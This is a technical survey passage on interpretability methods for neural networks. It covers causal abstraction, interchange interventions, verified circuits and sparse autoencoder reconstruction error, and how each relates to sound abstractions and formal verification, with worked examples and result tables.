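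A concept bottleneck model applies the same idea to the network itself. Its lower part predicts a list of human concepts, such as "wings" and "beak", and its upper part calculates the answer from these predictions alone. The answer therefore depends on the concept predictions by design, unlike with a probe.

The scores can still encode information beyond the concepts they are named after, a problem known as leakage. Suppose that 0.6 and 0.9 both count as "wings present". The upper part of the network can treat the two values differently, so the network may learn to use the difference to encode something else, such as the colour of the background. A proof about the scores would remain correct, but a reader who takes this score to represent only wings would misunderstand what was proved.

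Rounding every score to 0 or 1 closes this channel and makes verification much easier. With ten concepts, the upper part has only 1,024 possible inputs, so a verifier can check them all. But yes-or-no scores carry little information. Ding and colleagues note that when an autoencoder restricts some of its units in this way, details of the concept often leak into the unrestricted units.

Even without leakage, the lower part of a bottleneck model still has to recognise pedestrians from pixels, and it can miss one. Supervision makes misses easier to count, but only on the labelled images.

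### Patterns that people have no word for

A feature that matches a human concept poorly may still be meaningful. Zhang and colleagues discuss two arguments for this. John Hewitt, Robert Geirhos and Been Kim argue that networks use some concepts that people have no words for, and propose inventing words for them. Nick Cammarata argues that many apparently polysemantic neurons detect one coherent pattern. He thinks the InceptionV1 neuron that responds to cats and cars detects a shape they share.

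Zhang and colleagues found possible examples in Gemma-2-2B. One feature was on for forms of the word "add" and another for verbs related to sorting. Both were on for "add", "insert" and "delete", which form a sensible group that neither label describes. A rule for this group reached an F1 of 0.94. Other combinations had no discernible meaning, even though their features were on together 18 times as often as expected by chance.

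On this view, whether a feature is polysemantic depends on the words people use to describe it. A feature that is on for both cats and cars has false positives if it is labeled "cat", but may have none if it is labeled with the shape they share. The new label still needs the same tests as any other to check that it matches the on-condition.

A verifier can split a proof into cases using such a feature without naming it, and splitting on a coherent pattern may well work better than splitting on an arbitrary boundary. But safety requirements are written in terms of human concepts, such as pedestrians and stop signs. A feature that detects a shape common to pedestrians and lamp posts can help prove a requirement about pedestrians, but it cannot define which inputs the requirement covers.

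## Causal abstraction compared with sound abstraction

A feature can match its concept perfectly and still have no effect on the network's output, because a probe can detect information that the rest of the network does not use. To find out whether a network uses a piece of information, researchers change it inside the network and check whether the output changes accordingly. Causal abstraction extends this test from a single feature to a whole algorithm. Like predicate abstraction, it describes a large system with a smaller one, but an abstraction can satisfy one definition and not the other.

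### Swapping values between two inputs

*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) uses a task that psychologists have long used to study reasoning about relations. Given four items w, x, y and z, the answer is "same" if the pairs (w, x) and (y, z) are both equal or both unequal, and "different" otherwise. The obvious algorithm computes V₁, whether w equals x, and V₂, whether y equals z, then compares them. A network that answers correctly may or may not use this algorithm.

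A network small enough to check by hand takes items between 0 and 1 and computes the gap within each pair:

r = |w − x|, s = |y − z|

A linear layer without a ReLU then mixes the gaps to give the activation

a₁ = r + s, a₂ = r − s

The upper part computes |a₂|, which is |r − s|, and outputs "same" if this is below 1/2 and "different" otherwise. If every item is 0 or 1, the network is correct on all 16 possible inputs.

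To compare the network with the algorithm, a researcher specifies an alignment, which maps each of the algorithm's variables to a part of the activation and translates the numbers in that part into the variable's values. An interchange intervention tests the alignment with two inputs, a base and a source. The researcher runs the network on the base but replaces the part aligned with V₁ by its value on the source, then runs the algorithm on the base with V₁ set to its value on the source. The alignment passes if the two answers agree.

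The base (1, 1, 0, 1) has activation (1, −1), and the source (1, 0, 0, 0) has activation (1, 1). When V₁ comes from the source and V₂ from the base, both pairs count as unequal, so the algorithm outputs "same".

| Part taken from the source | New activation | Network's answer | Agrees with the algorithm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | (1, −1) | different | No |
| a₂ | (1, 1) | different | No |
| (a₁ + a₂)/2 | (2, 0) | same | Yes |

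Neither neuron represents V₁ by itself, but the combination in the last row equals r. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of tests in which the network and the algorithm agree. The 16 inputs form 256 base-source pairs, and aligning V₁ with r and V₂ with s gives 100% accuracy.

In a trained network, nobody knows the right combinations in advance. Distributed alignment search, which Geiger and Wu's group introduced, finds them by gradient descent. It rotates the activations with a matrix R and reserves the first k rotated coordinates for one variable. It then takes those coordinates from the source and the rest from the base, and rotates the result back. Training adjusts R to make the network's answers after these swaps match the algorithm's, while the network's weights stay fixed. The remaining coordinates can represent other variables or, as *Addressing divergent representations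 from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes, activity irrelevant to the algorithm. The original method needs a manual search for k, but a later version from *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) learns k together with R.

Geiger and colleagues reached 100% interchange accuracy with V₁ and V₂ on a small network trained for the equality task. They also reached 100% on a language model that judges whether one sentence implies another, where the two sentences differ in a single word. The variable was whether the first word entails the second, as "dog" entails "mammal". But the subspace for this variable turned out to contain the identities of the two words, not the relation between them. Geiger and colleagues could not break down V₁ and V₂ in this way in the equality network.

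A network can therefore score perfectly on interchange tests without ever storing the variable as a single yes-or-no value. Even in a subspace that passes every test, there may be no half-space that a verifier can use to split on "the first word entails the second".

### Where the two kinds of abstraction differ

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) defines the ideal case, in which the network and the algorithm agree exactly under every intervention that the alignment can translate. Trained networks rarely meet this standard, so researchers report interchange accuracy as a measure of approximate agreement.

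| | Causal abstraction | Sound abstraction |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | Exact in the definition, usually a percentage in practice | One-sided: it must include all real behaviour and may include more |
| Inputs | A sample of base and source pairs | Every permitted input |
| Activations | Those that interventions create, reachable or not | The reachable set |
| Result of an abstract step | One value | A set of possible values |
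| Typical sign of a poor abstraction | Lower accuracy | False alarms |

An abstraction can have a high score without being sound, as the equality network shows. Suppose the permitted items are all numbers from 0 to 1, and the alignment translates a gap below 1/2 as "equal". The input (0.4, 0, 0.6, 0) has r = 0.4 and s = 0.6, so the algorithm treats the first pair as equal and the second as unequal, and answers "different". The network computes |0.4 − 0.6| = 0.2 and answers "same". It therefore violates the requirement "if exactly one pair counts as equal, answer 'different'", which the algorithm satisfies, even though all the interchange tests on zeros and ones succeeded.

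A sound abstraction with the same two predicates would avoid the mistake by allowing both answers when r is below 1/2 and s is at least 1/2, because s − r could be anything above 0 and up to 1. Refinement can then add the predicates r ≤ 1/4 and s ≥ 3/4. When both hold, s − r is at least 1/2, so the answer must be "different".

The two methods also differ in which activations they count. In the earlier two-neuron network, taking a₁ from the source x = 1 and a₂ from the base x = −1 gives the activation (1, 1), which no input produces. A violation at (1, 1) is spurious in verification, but an interchange test counts the network's behaviour there as evidence. The equality network avoids this problem because its two pairs vary independently, which makes every combination of r from one input and s from another reachable.

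Conversely, a sound and useful predicate can fail the causal test, as the direction (1, −1) did in the two-neuron network. In the equality network, a third neuron a₃ = r with no connections to the upper part would be as useful in a proof as r, but swapping its value would never change the answer. Its interchange accuracy would be 50%, because V₁ has the same value on the base and the source in half of the 256 pairs.

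*Causal Abstraction* connects the two theories by treating abstract interpretation, the general framework behind sound program analysis, as a special case in which each high-level variable corresponds to a single low-level one. But its definition requires the low-level result, once translated, to equal the high-level result. Soundness requires only that the high-level result include the low-level one, and most of the over-approximations that verifiers use would fail the stricter condition.

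### Alignment maps that fit any algorithm

Distributed alignment search allows only rotations, but nothing in the definition of causal abstraction requires this. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, consider alignment maps that can be any invertible function of the activation. They prove that any algorithm for a task can then match any network under five assumptions:

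1. The possible inputs are countable, as finite texts and digital images are.
2. At every layer, different inputs give different activations.
3. At every layer, each possible output has some activation that produces it.
4. The network's neurons can be grouped so that they follow the order of the algorithm's steps.
5. The network solves the task.

Sutter and colleagues argue that these assumptions are reasonable for modern networks. They prove that the second holds almost surely for a transformer, the standard architecture of language models, with randomly initialized weights and exact arithmetic. The third may fail in theory but appears to hold for language models in practice. The small equality network violates the second assumption because the pairs (0, 0) and (1, 1) produce the same gap.

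The second and third assumptions explain why the match is so easy to obtain. If every input has its own activation, an alignment map can work like a lookup table that assigns to each activation the intermediate value the algorithm would compute. After a swap, the map has to turn the new combination of values back into an activation, and it can be built to return one that produces the algorithm's answer. The map then performs the algorithm's computation itself, so the match is no evidence of how the network reaches its answers.

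The proof shows only that such a map exists. To test whether training can find one, Sutter and colleagues returned to the equality task with a three-layer network and replaced the rotation with a reversible neural network. With rotations, accuracy fell substantially at the third layer, as Geiger and Wu's group had also found. With the non-linear map, it was close to perfect at every layer. The most complex maps reached over 80% accuracy even on networks with random weights. But for an algorithm that starts by copying the first item, accuracy stayed at about 50% with every type of map, which Sutter and colleagues attribute to the limited capacity of the maps they trained.

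They also tested Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters. In this task, a sentence introduces two people, one of them gives something to the other, and the model has to name the recipient. The algorithm has one intermediate value, the order in which the names appear. Only the two larger models had learned the task, but a non-linear map aligned the algorithm with models of all sizes, and the alignment was perfect when their weights were random. Such a map can therefore exist even when the network does not solve the task, although the theorem assumes that it does.

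A high score with an unrestricted map is therefore weak evidence for choosing a predicate. A verifier could still split on the resulting condition, but only by encoding the whole reversible network.

### Linear maps, complexity limits and held-out data

The simplest remedy is to allow only linear maps. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reported no known case of a pretrained language model representing a causal variable non-linearly, although small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences do. In the Pythia experiments, accuracy with linear maps roughly followed the largest model's success at the task during training. Sutter and colleagues found this suggestive but could not turn it into an argument for linearity. They also found that a linear map sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, which implies that the map had learned part of the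 task.

In *Parasite Features*, a follow-up from November 2026, Sutter, Yao and colleagues show that linear maps can also mislead. They describe a language model that chooses "is" or "are" according to whether the subject is singular or plural. They add a neuron that has no outgoing connections and records the subject's gender as −1 for a man and +1 for a woman. The neuron does not change the model's behaviour, and gender has no influence on the verb.

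A rotation can nevertheless make the new neuron appear to affect the verb. Let g be the new neuron and n a direction that makes the verb plural when it is positive, with n = −0.5 for singular subjects. "The man" then has (g, n) = (−1, −0.5) and "the woman" has (1, −0.5), so the model answers "is" for both. Suppose we swap the component along the diagonal (1, 1), with "the man" as base and "the woman" as source. The sum g + n rises from −1.5 to 0.5, and the swap splits this increase equally, adding 1 to each coordinate. The new activation is (0, 0.5), so the verb becomes "are". The swap has moved gender information into the direction that controls number, through a pathway that does not exist in the model.

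*Parasite Features* uses the term "parasite feature" for this combination of a direction that separates inputs and an unrelated direction that steers the output. It reports that distributed alignment search found such features in trained models, on verb agreement and two-digit addition, when the search used linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. High interchange accuracy is therefore necessary but not sufficient to conclude that the network itself uses a feature.

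Limiting the complexity of alignment maps raises a problem already known from concept probes. A powerful probe may learn the concept itself instead of detecting what the network represents, and researchers never agreed on how to balance a probe's accuracy against its complexity. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to strike this balance for alignment maps either. Verification sets a practical limit, since each non-linearity in the map makes the proof harder, but a map that is easy to verify does not necessarily describe how the network works.

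Held-out data are a better safeguard against memorisation. When Sutter and colleagues trained the map on one set of names and tested it on another, accuracy on the new names was low. A test on new sentences with familiar names would not have exposed the memorisation, so the held-out data must contain new values of the variables. Even such a test may not detect a parasite feature. In the example, the gender neuron would respond correctly to new nouns, and the misleading swap would work on them too.

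Finally, one network can match several algorithms. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) studies this non-uniqueness, and *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) notes that exact agreement under interventions does not by itself determine where the network represents each variable. Neither fact makes a sound proof invalid, because the proof needs only an adequate set of predicates, which does not have to be unique.

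### Sparse autoencoder features in interchange tests

Sparse autoencoders instead restrict the alignment to a fixed dictionary of features, learned by reconstructing activations before anyone runs an interchange test. This gives researchers less freedom to fit the alignment to the test, but the dictionary may contain no single feature for the variable of interest.

*Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) uses the RAVEL benchmark to select features in Gemma-2-2B that determine the model's answer about which country a city is in. A typical test inserts features from a sentence about Tokyo into one about Paris. The model should then answer "Japan" when asked for the country, while its answers about the city's language and continent should stay the same. An automatic search looks for the smallest set of features that achieves this across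 5,000 examples.

From dictionaries of about 65,000 features, the search selected 12,900 with a ReLU autoencoder, 2,828 with TopK and 3,654 with a TopK variant. These sets cover many cities and countries, so a single example uses far fewer features. Still, the algorithm's single "country" variable corresponds to thousands of separate conditions in the dictionary. An abstraction that tracked all of them would lose much of the simplicity that predicates are supposed to provide.

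Hoang and colleagues then removed individual features in different contexts and recorded how the model's output scores changed. Few features had a consistent effect along one direction. The country features more often had effects with a simple structure, usually spanning several directions. The effects of features involved in copying a word or applying a rule from the prompt scattered widely, as expected if the effect depends on which word the model is copying.

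Knowing that a feature is on may therefore give a verifier little information about the output unless the abstraction also tracks the context. The measured effects may also differ in the original model. To isolate one feature, Hoang and colleagues compared the autoencoder's reconstruction with and without it, so they measured the effects in a model that runs on reconstructed activations.

Hoang and colleagues cite 2025 work by Wu and others in which simpler baselines often outperformed autoencoder features at steering a model's behaviour. They also cite Arad and others, who distinguish features that mainly detect input patterns from features that have an understandable effect on the output.

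### Circuits that a verifier has checked

All the interchange tests so far used sampled inputs. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) show that a verifier can check a closely related claim for every input in a region. They study circuits, which are subsets of a network's components that are supposed to account for a particular behaviour. The components can be neurons or, in image networks, filters that each detect one pattern across the whole image.

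To test a circuit C, they fix every component outside it to a constant, usually zero, and compare the result with the full network f. For a region Z around some example images and a tolerance δ, the claim is

|f_C(x) − f(x)| ≤ δ for every x in Z

where f_C is the network with only the circuit active. Ordinary verifiers check one network at a time, so Hadad and colleagues place f and f_C side by side as a single larger network with a shared input, which they call a siamese encoding. The difference between the two outputs then becomes an ordinary output property. The shared input is essential. If the verifier bounded the two networks separately and subtracted the bounds, it would lose the connection between them, just as interval bounds do when they add x to −x.

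Their search starts with the whole network and removes one component at a time, as long as the verifier can prove the claim still holds. The baseline uses the same search but checks the difference only on the example images. Each circuit covers three images, and the region allows every pixel to change by a small amount.

| Network | Components | Sampled circuit: average size | Sampled circuits that hold on the region | Verified circuit: average size | Average time to find a verified circuit |
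|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 72 filters | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 34 neurons | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 48 filters | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| Aircraft taxiing (TaxiNet) | 8 filters | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

The sampled circuits took less than half a second each, but most failed somewhere in the region. The verified circuits were only slightly larger and held throughout the region by construction. The percentages exclude the 1% to 5% of cases where the verifier could not decide within its limit of 45 seconds per query.

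The guarantee depends heavily on the region and the tolerance. When the permitted change per pixel on the digit network rose from 0.01 to 0.05, the guarantee held for none of the sampled circuits, and the verified circuits grew to about 29 of the 34 neurons, too much of the network to explain much. The tolerance is also loose enough that the circuit may give a different answer from the network. The score of the correct class could differ by up to 2 for digits and photographs, and by up to 5 for traffic signs. Under a stricter rule for digits, which required the circuit to preserve half of the correct class's lead over the runner-up, 73% of the sampled circuits held. The sampled circuits averaged 5 neurons, compared with 12 for the verified ones.

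### Patching with every reachable value

Setting the other components to zero can create activations that the network never produces. Hadad and colleagues therefore also verify circuits under patching ranges, in which the components outside the circuit take any values they can jointly have on inputs from a region. The encoding again contains two copies, the full network running on a varying input z and the circuit running on a fixed image x. At each component outside the circuit, the second copy uses the value that the first computed.

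Replacing all activations outside the circuit on input x with their values on input z is an interchange intervention, with x as the base and z as the source. Under the algorithm, the output should stay within δ of its original value. The verifier checks this for every source in the region, whereas an ordinary interchange test checks only a sample.

Circuits that the baseline found by setting the outside components to zero passed this check in 38% to 58% of cases, depending on the network, and those it found using average values instead passed in 33% to 63%. These rates exclude the 31% of baseline circuits for photographs that the verifier could not decide. Verified circuits took between 3 minutes for aircraft taxiing and 90 minutes for photographs. For photographs, they kept about 66 of the 72 filters, so the method could prove very few filters dispensable at the chosen tolerance.

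A third encoding combines both kinds of variation, so that the base and the source each range over a region. A search that removes components one by one can stop even though several could still be removed together. In a network that computes ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) + x, for example, removing any one of the three terms changes the output for positive x, but removing the first two together does not. Hadad and colleagues prove that, under the third encoding, the search avoids this problem if the source region contains the base region and every mixture of component values from different source inputs is itself reachable.

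The second condition is unlikely to hold exactly when neurons depend on one another. In this example, the two ReLU terms always have the same value, so taking them from different inputs creates a combination of values that no input produces.

### From circuits to features

A verified circuit is a sound abstraction of the network on its region once the tolerance δ is included, because f(x) lies between f_C(x) − δ and f_C(x) + δ. If someone proves that the circuit's output stays below 3 and δ is 0.5, the network's output stays below 3.5. To certify the circuit, however, the verifier must analyse it together with the full network. For a single property, verifying the network directly may take less computation, and the circuit is worth certifying only if it is used for many properties or helps people understand the network. The merged networks of Elboher and colleagues do not need this joint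 analysis, because the way their weights are set guarantees the over-approximation.

Hadad and colleagues certify sets of neurons and filters, not learned directions, but the encoding could accommodate directions. For a feature with direction u of length one, an interchange intervention is

a′ = a_base + (u·a_source − u·a_base) u

The formula for a′ is linear in the two activations. A verifier could run the lower part h on both inputs, combine the results with this formula, pass a′ to the upper part g and compare g's output with the algorithm's. The interchange test would then cover every pair of inputs in the region.

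For the equality network, the check can be done by hand. Suppose each gap is at most 1/4 or at least 3/4, with r taken from any source and s from any base. If both gaps are small or both are large, they differ by at most 1/4 and the network answers "same". Otherwise they differ by at least 1/2 and it answers "different". On this region, the algorithm is both an exact causal abstraction under these swaps and a sound abstraction, so proofs about the algorithm carry over to the network.

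The computation needed to verify a larger network depends on how much of the autoencoder the check includes. Removing one ReLU feature from the raw activation means subtracting zᵢDᵢ, which adds a single ReLU to the encoding. Replacing the activation with its full reconstruction adds one ReLU for every feature whose sign the verifier cannot determine, and a dictionary can have 65,000 features. The largest network that Hadad and colleagues analysed had 72 filters, and even at that size the verifier left some queries undecided. Proofs about a transformer's overall accuracy and certified statements about its attention use different techniques to handle larger models.

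The comparison also needs an algorithm whose variables the verifier can compute from the input. If a concept has no formula, a second network could compute its value, as in the method of Xie and colleagues. The certificate would then cover agreement with that second network, including its mistakes. Without a formula or a second network, the verifier could still prove that changing the feature alters the output by at least, or at most, a certain amount throughout a region. That would establish whether the network depends on the feature there, regardless of how the feature is labeled.

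## Reconstruction error and guarantees that hold on average

A verifier that replaces an activation with its sparse autoencoder reconstruction is analysing a different network, as the example with â = 0.9a showed. Write the activation as

a = â + e

where e is the reconstruction error. The original network computes g(â + e), and the altered one computes g(â). A proof about g(â) carries over only with a limit on the difference between these outputs for every permitted input.

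Researchers who train autoencoders usually measure reconstruction error as an average over sampled text or images, and the guarantees they have derived from these measurements also hold on average.

### Why explained variance can mislead

The usual measure of reconstruction quality is explained variance. If ā is the average activation, the unexplained fraction is

(average of ‖a − â‖²) / (average of ‖a − ā‖²)

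and explained variance is one minus this fraction. The measure gives most weight to the directions along which activations vary most, whether or not the upper layers use them. Suppose an activation has two entries, one with variance 999 and the other with variance 1. An autoencoder that copies the first entry exactly and replaces the other with its average explains 99.9% of the variance. If g depends only on the entry with variance 1, the reconstruction has still lost everything that matters for the output.

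Many language models come close to this example. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, studied massive activations, which are extremely large values that early layers write into a few entries of the activation at certain tokens. Because of these values, a single direction can account for up to 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers. Delisle and Tan call the variance outside this direction content variance. If w is the dominant direction's share of the variance, then

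total unexplained fraction = w × (fraction unexplained along that direction) + (1 − w) × (fraction of content unexplained)

Autoencoders reproduce the dominant direction almost perfectly, so the first product is close to zero. This leaves

fraction of content unexplained ≈ total unexplained fraction / (1 − w)

For the language model Qwen-2.5-7B, w is 0.99888 and the total unexplained fraction is 0.00037. Dividing this fraction by 1 − w, which is 0.00112, gives 0.33. The autoencoders therefore explain 99.96% of the total variance but leave 33.0% of the content variance unexplained.

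Delisle and Tan also ran each model on the reconstructions and measured the increase in its loss. The loss is the average of −log₂ p, where p is the probability the model gives to the actual next token, so it is measured in bits.

| Model | Variance in the dominant direction | Total variance unexplained | Content variance unexplained | Increase in loss (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 0.44% | 14.1% | 0.12 |
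| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 6.67% | 21.7% | 0.12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 0.83% | 25.5% | 0.13 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 95.5% | 1.28% | 28.4% | 0.34 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 0.04% | 33.0% | 0.17 |

The Qwen autoencoders leave the smallest fraction of total variance unexplained in the table, and the Gemma autoencoders leave the largest, 180 times as large as Qwen's. Yet the Gemma reconstructions damage the model less than the Qwen ones do. The content figures predict the damage better, although Pythia-6.9B has a smaller unexplained fraction than Qwen on that measure and still loses twice as much.

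The dominant direction also takes up capacity in the autoencoder. At tokens with massive activations, about 63 of the 64 active features in the Qwen autoencoders had a noticeable component along this direction, which left almost none to represent anything else. Delisle and Tan remove this component before passing the activation to the autoencoder and add it back afterwards. For Qwen, this reduced the unexplained content from 33.0% to 21.8% and cut the increase in loss by 44%. For the other models, the unexplained content fell by at most 5% of its previous value. A verifier could easily do the same, because the removed component is a linear function of the activation.

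Not all published autoencoders have this problem. In three collections, for Gemma, Llama and GPT-2 models, the unexplained fraction of content was typically only 2–5% higher than the total unexplained fraction. In Qwen Scope, a collection for Qwen models, it was typically about 99 times as high. The developers of Qwen Scope had left activations of extreme length out of the training data. When Delisle and Tan also left them out of the test, the difference almost disappeared, but a proof about all permitted inputs has to cover the tokens that produce them.

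### Error that remains as dictionaries grow

A larger dictionary is the obvious way to reduce the error. When Delisle and Tan doubled the dictionary for GPT-2, the unexplained content fell from 14.9% to 13.1%. Whether further growth would eventually remove the error was the subject of an earlier study by Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*. They split the error into two parts:

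e = Ba + r

B is the matrix that best predicts the error from the activation, and r is the remainder, which no linear function of the activation can predict. The fit also includes a constant, which the formula omits. For published autoencoders on Gemma 2 models, the linear prediction accounted for 15% to 72% of the variation in the error.

The linear part of the error shrank as dictionaries grew, but in the middle layers of the Gemma models the remainder stayed roughly constant across dictionaries of very different sizes when the number of active features was fixed. At other layers the remainder fell somewhat. Large autoencoders also tended to have their biggest errors on the same tokens as small ones. Engels and colleagues tried a slower encoder that searches for better coefficients for each activation separately. It reduced total unexplained variance by 3–5% but left the remainder almost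 unchanged.

Both parts affect the model's predictions. When Engels and colleagues added either part back to the reconstruction, the model recovered some of its lost accuracy, roughly in proportion to that part's size. The linear part, Ba, is easy to handle in a proof because adding it to the reconstruction introduces no new ReLUs. The verifier would still have to bound the other part, r, which larger dictionaries did little to reduce.

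Narrowing the range of inputs helps more. In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) trained autoencoders for Gemma 2 models only on medical text, mostly exam questions. These explained about 15–20% more variance than general-purpose autoencoders and left a smaller error, a larger share of which was nonlinear. Verification already restricts the set of permitted inputs, so an autoencoder trained on inputs of that kind would probably have less error to bound. The gain does not extend to inputs outside the training domain.

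### From reconstruction error to output error

A small e is only useful if it leads to a small change in the output. Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, connect the two with a short chain of inequalities. They measure every error as a root mean square: square the length of the difference for each input, average over a distribution of inputs, and take the square root. This gives three quantities:

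- The reconstruction error, RE, compares a with â.
- The fidelity error, FE, compares the outputs g(a) and g(â).
- The model completeness error, MCE, is the lowest error with which any function of the autoencoder's coefficients z could reproduce g(a).

The chain also needs a limit on how strongly g can amplify a change in its input. The Lipschitz constant L of g is the smallest number for which

‖g(a) − g(a′)‖ ≤ L ‖a − a′‖

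holds for all activations a and a′. The result is

MCE ≤ FE ≤ L · RE

For the right-hand inequality, we set a′ = â. On every input, the output then changes by at most L times the length of the reconstruction error, and squaring, averaging and taking the root preserves the inequality. The left-hand inequality holds because decoding the coefficients and applying g is a function of the coefficients, so the best possible such function can't do worse.

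A low completeness error means that the coefficients contain almost all the information needed to compute the output, but the on-conditions may not. For example, if a single feature has a coefficient z between 0 and 1 and the network outputs z, the completeness error is zero, but if we know only that the feature is on, the output could be anywhere between 0 and 1. An abstraction that tracks only whether each feature is on can therefore lose most of the information that this theorem shows the coefficients contain.

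### How tight the chain is

Kůr and colleagues tested the chain on ResNet-50, an image classifier, using five methods of finding concepts, including a sparse autoencoder. The fidelity error was 25–27% of the bound L · RE when they cut the network just before the final linear layer. It was 9–11% when they cut it after the last residual stage, where the network still has a separate vector for each of 49 image positions. The method and the number of concepts made little difference.

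Most of the gap between the bound and the measured error comes from the direction of the error. Multiplying by the constant L gives the effect of an error that points entirely in the direction the final layer amplifies most. The measured errors spread over many directions, which reduces their effect to about 26% of that maximum. At the earlier cut, the network averages over the 49 positions before the final layer, and errors at different positions partly cancel, leaving about 38% of the error that would remain if it were identical at every position. Multiplying 0.26 by 0.38 gives about 0.10, which matches the measurement.

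Kůr and colleagues can't compute the completeness error exactly, because that would require trying every function of the coefficients, so they trained replacements for the upper part. The best ones reduced the fidelity error by at most about 9%. Retraining the upper part to work with the coefficients would therefore help little, and the information missing from the output is probably missing from the coefficients too.

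If the upper layers g and the decoder are both linear apart from constants, the chain also accounts for individual features, because g(â) is exactly a constant plus a contribution from each feature, proportional to its coefficient. This sum differs from g(a) only by the fidelity error. When Kůr and colleagues used a nonlinear decoder instead, the contributions no longer added up exactly, and the theoretical bound on the discrepancy was hundreds of times larger than the measured discrepancy.

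In all these tests, the part of the network above the cut was linear, which made L easy to compute. A cut further down leaves nonlinear layers above it. Multiplying the Lipschitz constants of the layers still gives a valid L, but the product can be far too large. For example, if each of ten layers can at most double an error, the product is 1,024, even if no error doubles at every layer.

### Large errors on rare inputs

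The chain bounds the root mean square error, so the error on a single input can be much larger than the bound. If a fraction q of inputs has an output error of size t and the rest have none, the root mean square error is t√q. An error of 100 on one input in a million therefore gives a fidelity error of only 0.1.

The bound does limit how common such errors can be. For any threshold t, the share of inputs with an output error of at least t is no more than

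(L · RE / t)²

If L · RE is 0.1, at most 1% of inputs can have an error of 1 or more, and at most one in a million can have an error of 100 or more. This guarantee is useful for some purposes, but it holds only for the distribution over which the errors were averaged. If that distribution is a dataset, the guarantee covers only the inputs in the dataset. An input that someone constructs to cause a failure may have zero probability under the distribution.

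In the Qwen autoencoders, the average squared error outside the dominant direction was 18 times as large at the 1.88% of tokens with the longest activations as at other tokens. These few tokens contributed about a quarter of the total squared error. Their error was still only about 5% of the activations' length or less, so it may do less harm than its absolute size suggests. In GPT-2 and Pythia-1.4B, tokens with long activations instead had smaller errors than ordinary ones, a difference that an average over all tokens does not reveal.

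### A certificate for the average loss

Kůr and colleagues bound the change in the output but leave open how much the error matters for a model's task. In *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026) address this question for language models. They run the upper layers on the reconstruction and use this proxy model to derive an upper bound on the original model's expected loss on new text. If the bound is low enough to be informative, they conclude that the reconstruction preserves enough of what the model uses to predict the next token.

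The method needs a bounded loss, so Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal average each predicted probability with that of a uniform guess. For Llama-3-8B, which chooses among about 128,000 tokens, this keeps the loss between about 1 and 18 bits, a range of width Δ of about 17 bits. A model that gives every token the same probability has a loss of 16.97 bits, so they treat any bound above this value as vacuous.

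They then collect a pool of features. Using 2.24 million tokens of calibration text, they record every feature that is among the 64 strongest at least once. The restricted proxy may use only features from this pool. With a separate sample of N held-out sequences, the certificate holds with 95% probability:

model's expected loss ≤ proxy risk + reconstruction-loss gap + Δ × support mismatch + sampling terms

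The proxy risk is the average loss of the restricted proxy on the held-out sequences. It alone does not bound the original model's loss, since the proxy could have a lower loss than the original.

The reconstruction-loss gap accounts for that possibility. It is the absolute difference between the original model's loss and the loss of a proxy that may use the whole dictionary, computed for each sequence and then averaged.

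The support mismatch is the share of held-out inputs for which at least one of the 64 strongest features is not in the pool. On these inputs, the losses of the restricted and unrestricted proxies could differ by up to Δ, so the certificate adds the full Δ for each. On all other inputs, the two proxies are identical.

The sampling terms allow for the chance that the held-out sequences are unrepresentative. They come from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of a bounded quantity is likely to be from its expected value. With δ = 0.05 for 95% confidence, they are

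2Δ √(ln(3/δ) / 2N) + Δ √(ln(6/δ) / 2N)

so four times as much data halves them.

For layer 30 of Llama-3-8B, close to the output, and 10,000 sequences, the four terms add up to

6.206 + 0.915 + 0.049 + 0.748 ≈ 7.92 bits

The model's measured loss is 5.3 bits. Applying Hoeffding's inequality to the model without the autoencoder gives a bound of 5.50 bits. The certificate is therefore a worse bound on the model's loss than this simple test. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal accept this because the direct bound doesn't measure anything about the autoencoder.

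### Llama-3-8B layer by layer

The result depends strongly on the layer where the reconstruction replaces the activation. In the table below, the limit of the bound is the value it approaches as the number of held-out sequences grows and the sampling terms vanish. The last column is the share of tokens for which the model and the unrestricted proxy have the same most likely next token.

| Layer | Proxy's loss (bits) | Reconstruction-loss gap (bits) | Support mismatch | Limit of the bound (bits) | Same top prediction |
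|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15.7 | 10.4 | 0.9% | 26.3 | 1% |
| 8 | 15.1 | 9.9 | 1.4% | 25.2 | 0% |
| 12 | 12.1 | 6.8 | 2.0% | 19.3 | 15% |
| 16 | 10.7 | 5.4 | 5.2% | 17.05 | 18% |
| 20 | 8.7 | 3.5 | 2.0% | 12.5 | 36% |
| 24 | 7.9 | 2.6 | 1.2% | 10.7 | 47% |
| 28 | 7.8 | 2.6 | 0.9% | 10.5 | 50% |
| 30 | 6.2 | 0.9 | 0.3% | 7.2 | 67% |

For layers 4 to 16, the limit is above 16.97 bits, so with these measurements no amount of held-out data can make the certificate informative. At layer 4, the proxy is hardly better than a uniform guess. At layer 16, the limit is less than 0.1 bits too high, and the support mismatch accounts for 0.88 bits of it, so more calibration text might bring it below 16.97 bits. At layer 30, eight times as much text reduced the mismatch from 24.7% to 0.3%.

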